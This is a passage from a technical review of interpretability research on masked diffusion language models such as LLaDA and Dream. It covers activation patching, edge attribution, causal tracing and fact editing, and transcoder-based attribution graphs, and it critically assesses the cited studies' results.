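As with average feature activations, $\mu_\tau$ would move steadily from $m$ to $v$ as the text filled in, even if $m$ and $v$ stayed the same. The averages would track the stage of generation perfectly even if no single vector contained any information about it. Steering towards a later stage would then push every position away from a typical masked vector and towards a typical visible one, which could raise confidence without involving a clock.

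This may also explain why a single direction accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation between the averages in most layers. It doesn't explain everything, because the averages lie along a curve and the formula produces a straight line if $m$ and $v$ are constant. Calculating separate averages for masked and visible positions would show how much it explains. This weakness doesn't affect the probe results or the patching experiment by Catruna and Radoi, which compares the same position in two runs.

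Rulli and colleagues also found that the models correct changes made in early layers. When they shifted the clock at layer 6 of LLaDA, the probes' estimates had mostly returned to normal by the last layers. Shifting the clock towards the very end of generation was harder to correct, especially in the first denoising steps. This supports the idea that later layers recalculate the mask rate, which they can do because the masks haven't changed.

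Steering the clock reduced Dream's accuracy on GSM8K much more than LLaDA's. LLaDA's accuracy was 84.3 percent without steering and between 81.0 and 84.1 percent with it. Dream's fell from 68.8 percent to at most 61.5 percent, and to 23.1 percent when Rulli and colleagues steered it towards the end of generation. Dream then often produced end-of-text tokens near the start of its answer, which made it fill the rest with more of them. The direction they used therefore makes particular tokens more likely, as well as representing the mask rate.

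The clock might explain why extra masks reduce LLaDA's accuracy in the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, since extra masks make the text look less complete. Rulli and colleagues found that steering had little effect on LLaDA's accuracy, which is weak evidence against this explanation. The evidence is weak because they steered at layer 29 of 32, by which point the model may already have retrieved the relevant examples.

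### What the clock means for pooled data

Sparse autoencoders, average vectors and many probes use activations from all stages of generation. If every activation vector contains information about the mask rate, these tools will capture it whether or not researchers are interested in it.

An SAE may use several features to represent the clock. Its constant term can absorb the clock's average value, but the variation around that average must be represented by the features or left in the reconstruction error. A feature for some other concept may also respond slightly to the mask rate, so it would appear to emerge during generation whatever the text is about.

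Rulli and colleagues conclude that probes and similar tools don't need the stage of generation as a separate input, because the vectors already contain it. For SAEs, their argument is more convincing in early and middle layers than in deep ones. An SAE encoder applies a linear formula before it removes negative values, so it may be unable to extract the stage of generation where linear probes fail. Supplying the mask rate directly could still help there.

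Researchers could also remove information about the step from the activations before training the sparse autoencoder. Yeung and colleagues normalised their image model's activations separately at each step, which removes differences in average and spread between steps. For text, researchers would also need to separate masked positions from visible ones. They should restore what the normalisation removed before putting a reconstruction back into the model, because the patching results suggest that later layers use it.

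Pooling can also make a dataset seem larger than it is, because neighbouring steps are similar. In the same image model, a linear formula based on the previous step explained 67 percent of the variance at later steps.

### How far the findings extend

Several standard methods worked on the small diffusion models with no change to their basic procedure: disabling heads, training linear probes, patching activations between runs, and splitting attention scores into contributions from earlier components. Repeated random tokens were still a useful test.

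The usual test for induction heads needs to change for masked diffusion models. In an autoregressive model, it checks whether the second occurrence of a token attends to the token that followed the first occurrence. In a masked diffusion model, the relevant attention goes from the mask to the token at the matching position in the other copy. A researcher who ran the original test could conclude that the model has no induction heads, even if it copies repeated text well.

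It is less certain that large models use the same circuit. Catruna and Radoi studied models without MLPs, which contain most of the parameters in a standard transformer and could change both the clues and the copying. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) found similar pairs of heads in masked protein models that have MLPs, so MLPs don't prevent this kind of circuit from forming. LLaDA, which has 32 layers, could still have several other ways to copy text.

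The task is also artificial. It uses random tokens to isolate copying, but in ordinary text a model can often predict a missing word from its neighbours without any repetition. Researchers could test whether the corresponding heads in LLaDA contribute to in-context learning by disabling them and measuring the model's performance on prompts with worked examples.

Both findings also depend on masks. DiffusionGemma corrupts text with random tokens instead, so the corruption rate can't be computed by counting masks, and the neighbouring tokens that a head would match may have been replaced by random ones.

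## Patching experiments in large diffusion models

Catruna and Radoi could examine the attention heads of their small diffusion models one by one, but Dream has 784 heads and 28 MLPs, with hundreds of thousands of possible connections between them. To study models of this size, researchers either estimate the importance of all the connections at once or focus on a narrow behaviour, such as recalling a fact. Both approaches compare a run on a clean prompt with a run on a corrupted one.

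### From patching to edge scores

Activation patching needs a full extra forward pass for every layer and position it tests, so a detailed search of a large model takes a lot of compute (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026). Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces most of these passes with gradients. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output logits. (Circuit tracing uses smaller units, the features of a transcoder.) Each edge's score estimates how much the output would change if only the information passing along that edge changed from its corrupted value to its clean one.

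The version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$a_{u\to v} = (z_u - z_u')\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M(x_k)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $M$ is the measure of success, such as the logit of the right answer. The gradient $\nabla_v M$ measures how sensitive $M$ is to the input of $v$, averaged over $m$ inputs $x_k$ that blend the two prompts in different proportions.

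The averaging prevents a common error. Suppose a component outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the answer's logit rises one-for-one with this output until the output reaches 1, then stays flat. The true effect is then 1, but plain EAP gives the edge a score of 0 if it takes the gradient at 3, where it is zero. The gradients at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the output difference of 3 gives the correct score of 1.

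Researchers then keep the highest-scoring edges as a candidate circuit and, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes, check it by disabling all the others. The check matters because the scores are approximations. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution patching is fast but unfaithful to the full model. When the method keeps very few edges, it drops some heads that are known to work together on a standard test.

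In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo adapted EAP-IG to diffusion models. The clean and corrupted runs have the same masks and denoising schedule and differ only in the visible context, so a difference in the number of masks can't affect the scores. The researchers averaged the scores over the denoising steps. However, a fixed schedule leaves out any influence the context has on which position the sampler fills first.

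### Two diffusion models and their parents

Kong and colleagues compared Dream and DiffuLLaMA with their autoregressive parents, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. The examples below are illustrations of the four tasks.

| Task | Example, with the answer in bold | Answer length in tokens | What the corruption changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Anna and Tom went home. Anna gave a book to **Tom** | 1 | the names |
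| Greater-than | The film came out in 1975 and became popular in **1976** | 2 | the first year |
| Countdown | Target 24, numbers 4, 6, 8: **6 × (8 − 4)** | 12–13 | the target and the order of the numbers |
| Semantic infilling | She chopped the **fresh vegetables** and put them in the soup | 3–4 | an item in the context |

They class IOI and greater-than as left-to-right tasks and the other two as global tasks, because Dream became more certain of the answer tokens in the global tasks when it could also use the text to their right. (In IOI, the answer is the last word, so there is no text to its right.)

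For each pair and task, they analysed 500 examples that both models had solved. This keeps failures out of the comparison, but on Countdown it also removes the most interesting cases, the puzzles that Dream solved and its parent, Qwen, did not. Dream solved 47.7 percent of the 2,500 puzzles and Qwen 23.6 percent, but only 507 were solved by both, so the comparison leaves out more than half of Dream's successes.

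Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 strongest edges in each model and measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all edges in either set). They also compared the 100 components with the highest total scores. To summarise depth, they calculated a centre of attribution

$$\mathrm{CoG} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

where $A_l$ is the total attribution of the components in layer $l$. The table converts the overlaps of edges and components into approximate counts.

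| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Shared edges, of 1,000 | Shared components, of 100 | Centre, parent → diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Qwen/Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 19 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| IOI | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 22 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen/Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 68 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 21 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen/Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 17 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
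| Countdown | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 15 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen/Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 60 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 22 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

### Do left-to-right tasks keep their circuits?

Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training largely preserves inherited pathways for left-to-right tasks and reorganises them for global ones. The overlaps give this conclusion little support. Dream shares more edges with Qwen on infilling, a global task, than on IOI, and it shares almost the same number of important components on IOI as on Countdown. DiffuLLaMA's edge overlaps fall in the expected order, but they are low for every task.

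A low overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. Qwen's graph has about 940,000 possible edges, so two random sets of 1,000 would share about one. Even the 16 shared edges on Countdown are well above that. A better baseline would be a copy of Qwen given the same amount of further training without masks, because ordinary training might also change which edges rank highest.

The overlap also depends on the prompts. When Kong and colleagues used a harder IOI corruption that swapped the two names, the overlap between Qwen and Dream rose from 0.193 to 0.390. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that a single autoregressive model can use distinctly different circuits for different IOI formats. GPT-2's circuits, for example, changed with the order of the names. An overlap of 0.193 between two models may therefore be no lower than some overlaps within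 one model.

The depth results are more consistent between the two pairs. Attribution moved to much earlier layers on Countdown and infilling, and to slightly later ones on IOI. It also moved earlier on greater-than, by 4.3 layers in Dream and 5.6 in DiffuLLaMA, although greater-than is supposedly a left-to-right task. In both pairs, the shift towards early layers grows with the length of the answer, which ranges from one token in IOI to 12 or 13 in Countdown. Four tasks are too few to separate the effect of answer length from that of needing context on both sides.

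Kong and colleagues ran greater-than with two, four and eight denoising steps, and the shift in Dream barely changed, so extra steps alone don't explain it. The same test on infilling, however, casts doubt on the main result for that task. Dream's centre was about 10.6 with both two and four steps, but 3.8 in the main result, which used three. There is no obvious reason why three steps would lower it so much. If 10.6 is the better figure, infilling shifted by only 3.1 layers, less than greater-than, and Countdown is the only one of Dream's four tasks with a dramatic shift.

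An average layer can also be misleading. For IOI and Countdown, the appendix lists 30 top edges for each model. In Dream's list for Countdown, 14 edges start at the input or in layer 0, and the other 16 start in layer 21 or later. Only two edges in Qwen's list start at the input or in layer 0. Dream thus seems to have gained strong connections at the beginning of the network while keeping many late ones, so a centre of 4.8 doesn't mean that its strongest edges are concentrated around layer 5.

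These lists also contradict the claim about inherited circuits, at least for Dream. Dream shares 12 of the 30 listed edges with Qwen on Countdown but only three on IOI, while DiffuLLaMA shares three with LLaMA on Countdown and 20 on IOI. Kong and colleagues report that the Countdown overlap between Qwen and Dream was at most 0.041 for every set size from 50 to 1,000. That allows only about four shared edges among the top 50, fewer than the 12 in the lists. The lists and the overlaps therefore probably come from different runs or rankings, and neither is a reliable basis for counting inherited edges.

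Kong and colleagues describe the 1,000 edges as summaries of attribution, not complete circuits. They did not disable all the other edges to see whether the 1,000 were enough for the task. They also averaged their scores over 500 examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that this kind of search assumes that a task has a single mechanism. If Dream solves some Countdown puzzles in one way and some in another, the edges with the strongest average scores may not describe either method.

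### What the ablations test

Disabling the edges that the two models share reduced IOI accuracy to 28.1 percent, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4 percent. The shared edges are clearly important for the task. A stricter control would use unshared edges with equally high scores, because edges that rank highly in two models are likely to be stronger than average.

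For Countdown, Kong and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the top-ranked components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model, and accuracy fell from 91.2 to 35.2 percent. It fell only to 89.4 percent when they disabled the same number of random dimensions or of components in layers 16 to 24. The starting accuracy is puzzling because it is about twice Dream's accuracy on all the puzzles, but below the 100 percent one would expect on puzzles chosen because the model solves them.

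This experiment is evidence that early layers matter in the diffusion model, but it doesn't test whether they became more important during diffusion training. Kong and colleagues did not disable layers 2 to 8 in Qwen, where they may matter just as much. The test also leaves out layers 0 and 1, where all the early edges in Dream's list begin, and layers 25 to 27, where most of the late edges begin.

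### A logit lens for single components

The ordinary logit lens reads the whole residual stream, while a component-wise logit lens reads a single contribution to it. If $h_c$ is the output of one attention head or MLP, then

$$\mathrm{logits}_c = W_U\,h_c$$

ranks the tokens that this component favours directly. It leaves out whatever the component contributes by influencing later components, so a head in an early layer can be essential and still look meaningless.

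For IOI, Kong and colleagues applied this lens to the 100 components with the most attribution in each model. They measured how far the logits of personal names exceeded those of the other tokens among each component's top ten. The median advantage was 0.90 in Qwen, 0.89 in LLaMA, 0.31 in Dream and 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA. An advantage of 0.90 multiplies a token's probability by about 2.5, while one of 0.05 barely changes it. Yet names made up 13.2 percent of the top tokens in Dream and only 7.9 percent in Qwen. Kong and colleagues infer that the autoregressive models rely on a few components that strongly favour names, while the diffusion models spread the same evidence over many components.

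The results for greater-than and infilling are less clear. The measure here is the average gap between a component's two highest logits.

| Task | Qwen | Dream | LLaMA | DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 3.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Infilling | 3.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Qwen differs from all three other models, including LLaMA, which is also autoregressive. If diffusion training caused the difference, LLaMA should be closer to Qwen than to Dream.

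The size of Qwen's vectors may be part of the explanation. Doubling a component's output doubles every gap between its logits without changing which tokens it favours, and the formula doesn't normalise for this. On the greater-than task, the mean logit listed for the layer 26 MLP was 198 in Qwen and 7.6 in Dream. A few components with very large outputs could also raise Qwen's average gap, so medians would be more informative, as in the IOI analysis.

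Kong and colleagues also used automatic labels for individual coordinates of the residual stream in the first five layers. For Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the most common label in DiffuLLaMA was "synonyms for happiness or joy". They treat the labels as noisy and interpret only their overall distribution, but labels this implausible make even the distribution doubtful.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

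Causal tracing is a form of activation patching for factual recall. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of □", a researcher corrupts the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer favours "Paris". The researcher then restores the original activations at one position and layer at a time. If restoring an activation brings "Paris" back, it carried information the model needed. The usual measure is the share of the lost probability that returns:

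$$\frac{P_{\mathrm{restored}}-P_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}-P_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

In autoregressive models, the method typically finds two sites. One is in the MLPs of the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject, where the model seems to look up the fact. The other is in the attention of the upper layers at the position that produces the answer.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same two sites in LLaDA and Dream. They added eight masks after the prompt and read the answer at the first mask in a single forward pass. They corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its embeddings and left the masks unchanged. They found the same early site when they measured importance with gradients or by disabling MLPs.

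The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence. Depending on the level of confidence, LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57 percent as high as LLaMA 3's, and Dream's was 41 to 72 percent as high as Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread factual recall over more layers and positions.

Park and Jo restored one token position at a time, which may account for some of the difference. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, corrupted the subject by masking it, which is closer to how these models are trained. In LLaDA, restoring layers 0 to 8 at the subject recovered 94 percent of the lost probability. Recall in LLaDA can therefore be concentrated in one region even if no single position accounts for most of it.

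Guo and colleagues also identified what the region does. Restoring the attention of layer 0 recovered 24 percent, restoring the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 recovered 78 percent, and restoring both recovered 94 percent. They then limited which tokens the subject could attend to in layer 0. The attention layer kept 84 percent of its effect when the subject could attend only to the words that express the relation, such as "is in the city of", and 21 percent when it could attend only to the whole subject. The first layer thus adds the relation to the vector at the subject, and the next eight use the combined vector to retrieve the fact. The same happened in Dream.

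An autoregressive model can't combine the subject and relation in this way when the relation follows the subject, because causal attention hides the relation from the subject's position. Earlier research found that such models gather many attributes of the subject at its position, then select the relevant one at the end of the prompt. The early site is in the same place in both kinds of model, but it holds different information.

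When Guo and colleagues restored windows of ten layers in LLaDA, they found a second peak at the subject, around layers 18 to 25. They warn that this peak is an artefact of restoring several layers together, because no single MLP there had an effect above about 0.03. But no single early MLP had a larger effect either, and the early MLPs are clearly important as a group, so the single-layer test is not enough to dismiss the later peak.

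### Editing facts at the traced site

If a model looks up facts at the early site, changing the weights there should change the facts. Editing methods such as MEMIT treat part of an MLP as a memory that turns a key vector $k$, which identifies the subject, into a value vector $v$, which leads to the answer. They first search for a value $v^*$ that makes the model give a new answer, then make a small change $\Delta$ to the weights $W$ so that

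$$(W+\Delta)\,k \approx v^*$$

Park and Jo adapted MEMIT by placing one mask after the prompt for each token of the new answer. Edits at the last subject token worked best, as in autoregressive models. On CounterFact, a benchmark where nearly all answers are a single token, 91 percent of edits succeeded in LLaDA and 97 percent in Dream, compared with 99 percent in LLaMA 3 and 100 percent in Qwen.

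Longer answers exposed a weakness. The table shows the percentage of successful edits for 200 facts of each length.

| Answer tokens | LLaMA 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

The search for $v^*$ used only inputs in which the whole answer was masked. During generation, the model fills in one part of the answer first, then predicts the rest from an input that the search never covered. When the new answer was "trance", split into "tr" and "ance", LLaDA sometimes wrote "dance" or "trit". To test this explanation, Park and Jo took edits after which the model predicted every token correctly from a fully masked answer, then revealed the correct first token. In LLaDA, at least one remaining prediction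 then became wrong in 33 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the answer's length.

Their correction adds partly revealed answers, in which randomly chosen tokens are visible, to the search for $v^*$. It gave the improvements in the table and worked under five different decoding orders. Some of the gain came from a longer search. For four-token answers in LLaDA, searching longer with fully masked answers raised success from 27 to 39 percent, and adding partly revealed answers raised it to 73 percent.

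Successful edits are only weak evidence about where a model stores a fact. In LLaDA, the layers where tracing found the largest effects were also the best layers to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well in later layers where tracing found little effect. A change to the weights can insert a new answer at a point the model doesn't normally use to recall the old one, much as steering can work through an unused pathway.

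Edits also fail to carry over to the reverse question. If an edit makes Lionel Messi play for a new team, the reverse question is who plays for that team. Bidirectional attention could in principle help, but Guo and colleagues found that LLaDA scored 22.4 percent on such questions before editing and 22.5 percent after a forward edit. When the team is visible and the player is masked, the model looks up the player at the team's position, where the edit has no effect. Adding a separate edit for the reverse direction raised the score to 42.0 percent, and fitting both edits to several masked versions of the sentence raised it to 63.2 percent. Dream's final score was 83.6 percent.

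### How much of Qwen remains in Dream?

Measurements of the vectors suggest that Dream has kept a lot from its parent model, Qwen. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after each layer. In LLaDA, it stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 layers, so these layers changed the direction of the vectors only slightly. Qwen had no such plateau, and Dream's curve followed Qwen's closely.

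They then tested each model with some of its layers skipped. They chose the layers that changed the vectors least, but never skipped two in a row. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA Instruct | Dream Base | Dream Instruct | Qwen2.5 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 74 | 80 | 62 |
| 2 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 51 |
| 4 | 74 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
| 6 | 74 | 16 | 3 | 4 |

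LLaDA scored almost as well without the six skipped layers, while the scores of the instruction-tuned versions of Dream and Qwen collapsed. With eight layers removed, LLaDA kept 94 percent of its original score under the ban on skipping neighbouring layers and 40 percent without it. This difference may explain why LLaDA solved none of Zhong and colleagues' ten problems without layers 1 to 4, although most of the layers that Goel and colleagues skipped were also in the first half of the network.

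Goel and colleagues argue that LLaDA is tolerant because it was trained from scratch with diffusion. But LLaDA is the only such model in the study, and it also differs from Qwen in its training data and number of layers, so the cause is uncertain. A comparison with LLaMA 3, whose architecture is similar to LLaDA's, would help. The evidence that Dream inherited its fragility from Qwen is stronger, because Dream was also trained with diffusion but behaves like Qwen.

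This does not contradict the finding that Dream and Qwen share only 16 of their 1,000 strongest edges on Countdown, because Goel and colleagues compared successive layers within each model and never compared Dream's vectors directly with Qwen's. If one model's vector changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another's changes from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), the similarity between the two layers is 0 in both models, although their vectors differ at each layer.

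Attribution scores could differ even if the vectors were identical. Suppose an MLP in both models outputs (10, 1) for the clean prompt and (10, −1) for the corrupted one. If later layers multiply the second number by 3 in Qwen and by 0.1 in Dream, switching prompts changes the output by 6 in Qwen and by 0.2 in Dream. The edge would rank highly in Qwen and might not be on the list in Dream. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the large first number, which doesn't affect the attribution score because it is the same for both prompts.

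Diffusion training could therefore leave most of a vector unchanged but alter a small part that matters for a particular task, or alter how later layers use the vector. Factual recall may be an example. Dream and Qwen both rely on early MLPs at the subject's last token, but in Dream the vector there also contains the relation.

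## Circuit tracing with transcoders and attribution across steps

Patching can show that an MLP in Dream matters for a task but not what it contributed, because a single MLP does many unrelated jobs. Circuit tracing divides the MLPs into features and builds an attribution graph, which maps how strongly each feature influenced later ones on one input.

### Replacing MLPs with features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are awkward for this purpose. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A link between two such features that passes through an MLP therefore has no fixed strength. They use a transcoder instead, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input $h$:

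$$z = \sigma(W_E\,h + b_E), \qquad \hat{m} = W_D\,z + b_D$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the feature activations $z$ to zero, and $\hat{m}$ is the predicted output. An SAE uses the same formula but reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this to cross-layer transcoders. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, which makes graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to understand, but it hides the chain if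 the real model uses one.

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence. This is too inaccurate for explaining a single answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and they freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run. The local replacement then matches the original output on that prompt exactly, but the match is guaranteed by construction and so is no evidence that the features are the right ones.

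### The weight of one edge

With attention and normalisation frozen, everything between two features is linear. For ordinary transcoders, the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J$ describes how a change in the residual stream at the source reaches the target through the residual connections and the frozen attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text, splits the weight into the same decoder, matrix and encoder. For cross-layer transcoders, the formula adds up one such term for each layer the source contributes to before the target.

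Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is □" and each vector has two numbers. A "France" feature at the word "France" has an activation of 4 and the decoder vector (1, 3), so it adds (4, 12) to the residual stream there. The path to a "say Paris" feature at the mask has three stages:

1. An attention head at the mask gives "France" a weight of 0.5. The head doubles the first number and discards the second, so it adds 0.5 × (8, 0) = (4, 0) at the mask.
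2. The normalisation divides this by 2, which leaves (2, 0).
3. The "say Paris" feature has the encoder vector (1.5, 1), so it receives 2 × 1.5 = 3.

The edge weight is 3. In the formula, $J$ multiplies the first number by 0.5 and the second by 0, so $d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$ is 0.75, and multiplying by the activation of 4 gives 3. If a "capital" feature adds 1 and a transcoder error subtracts 0.5, the total input to "say Paris" is 3.5. The incoming edges always add up to the target's input, apart from constant terms.

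A full graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most affect the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20 percent. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour sports in general, and another ran from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball. Suppressing either group of features made "basketball" much less likely but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

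Such tests are necessary because the local replacement model may respond to changes differently from the real one. Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of disturbances in the two models, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

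### What carries over within one denoising step

The MLPs are the easiest part to transfer. An MLP works on each position separately, so a transcoder doesn't depend on whether attention runs in one direction or both. Like an SAE, it would have to be trained on both masked and visible positions at all mask rates.

The algebra also holds for bidirectional attention. Frozen attention is still a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, whether earlier or later, and the graph still has no loops within one pass. The incoming edges therefore add up to the target's input as before. The noise level that MDLM and SEDD take as an extra input is constant during a pass, so its effect can be frozen too.

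Model size is not much of an obstacle either. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, using 300 million tokens and 17 hours on eight H100 processors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on Qwen3-8B, which is about as large as LLaDA and Dream. That transcoder left 27 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained while using 360 active features per token across 36 layers.

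Some details of these recipes may not suit diffusion models. Zhuo and colleagues discard vectors more than 20 times longer than average, nearly all of which occur at the first token of a text. If LLaDA's unusually long vectors change position as its attention sinks do, the same filter could remove positions that matter at some steps.

### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention gives a graph that shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. In the worked example, the head at the mask gave "France" a weight of 0.5. Suppose that weight would be 0.1 without the word "capital". Removing "capital" would then reduce the contribution of "France" from 3 to 0.6, but the graph has no edge for this effect.

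Attribution graphs omit the main part of induction, which is how the model chooses where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph has edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came before it. They found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". One was a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter's earlier appearance but left out how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

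The problem is probably worse for masked diffusion models. In the induction circuit that Catruna and Radoi found, earlier heads have to prepare both sides of the match. A frozen graph would show the copied token but omit all of this matching. The same omission could occur well beyond repeated text, since a masked position always has to gather context before it can attend to anything specific.

A possible remedy is to explain the attention scores too. Each score depends on pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders typically have about a hundred active features at each position, which gives one head about 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions. Catruna and Radoi had far fewer pairs because they split attention scores by a few whole components, such as the output of a previous-token head, instead of by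 features.

### Why a graph stops at the end of a step

An attribution graph of one forward pass ends at the logits. The next pass depends on which tokens the sampler keeps, and a linear edge can't represent that selection.

Suppose a masked position has a logit of 2.0 for "Paris" and 1.9 for "Lyon", and the sampler keeps the top token. The next pass receives the embedding of "Paris", and would receive the same embedding if the "Paris" logit were 2.5 or 1.95. The derivative of the next input with respect to that logit is therefore zero, and so is the weight of any linear edge between the two steps. Yet a feature that contributed 0.2 to the "Paris" logit decided the outcome, because without it the next pass would have received "Lyon". The choice of which position to fill also has a zero derivative, even though a single feature can decide it.

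In autoregressive models, researchers avoid this problem by explaining one token at a time with the earlier ones fixed. The same approach works in a diffusion model whose sampler fills one position per step in random order. The log-probability of the run is then one term per decoded token plus a constant for the order, and each term can have its own graph.

An attribution graph that spans decoding steps explains only one run, and other runs can produce the same text. Four tokens can be decoded one at a time in 24 orders, and the probability of the text combines all of them. If the sampler first fills the positions where the model is most confident, the order also depends on the model's computation, and a graph that treats the order as given leaves out that part of the explanation.

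Some newer designs pass more than tokens between steps. The model in *Learned Relay Representations* also passes the last layer's vector to the next step, where it is added to the input. A linear edge could trace the connection between steps through that vector, but not the one through the discrete tokens.

DiffusionGemma can carry a distribution over candidate tokens from one step to the next. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* reports that keeping only the most probable candidate preserves most of the model's performance, with rare exceptions in which the other candidates matter, so most of the important information seems to pass through a discrete choice even there. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, an audit by Google DeepMind, found that researchers could interpret the intermediate vectors with the logit lens and remove the uninterpretable remainder without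 harming performance. It also cautions that being able to interpret the variables at each step doesn't mean understanding the algorithm that connects them.

### No graph for text yet, but one for images

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an attribution graph for a diffusion language model. The circuits that Kong and colleagues found with edge attribution patching connect whole heads and MLPs. Steerling-8B, the masked diffusion model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, can list the prompt tokens and internal concepts that contributed to an output, but this does not trace how one feature led to another.

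Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library for finding circuits of features, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* provides transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3. But Gemma 3, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B are all autoregressive, and none is the base model for Dream, DiffuLLaMA or DiffusionGemma. A first attribution graph for a text diffusion model would probably need newly trained transcoders.

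The nearest case is *DifFRACT*, published in June 2026, in which Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four denoising steps. Its first 19 blocks process the prompt and the image in two separate streams, which exchange information through attention in both directions. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in 16 of these blocks, and gave each transcoder the current step as an input. Without this input, the transcoders for the prompt had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Transcoders for LLaDA might need it less, since FLUX.1[schnell] itself receives the step and rescales its vectors accordingly, while LLaDA does not.

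They chose 20 combinations of a prompt and an image feature and built a graph for each one at each of the four steps, making 80 graphs. At the first step, 89.9 percent of the attribution came from the prompt's stream, which is unsurprising because the image is still noise and has little to contribute. By the last step, the prompt's share had fallen to 5.4 percent, and the image's stream supplied the rest. A related model, FLUX.1[dev], showed the same shift, and the shift in SD3.5-medium was about half as large.

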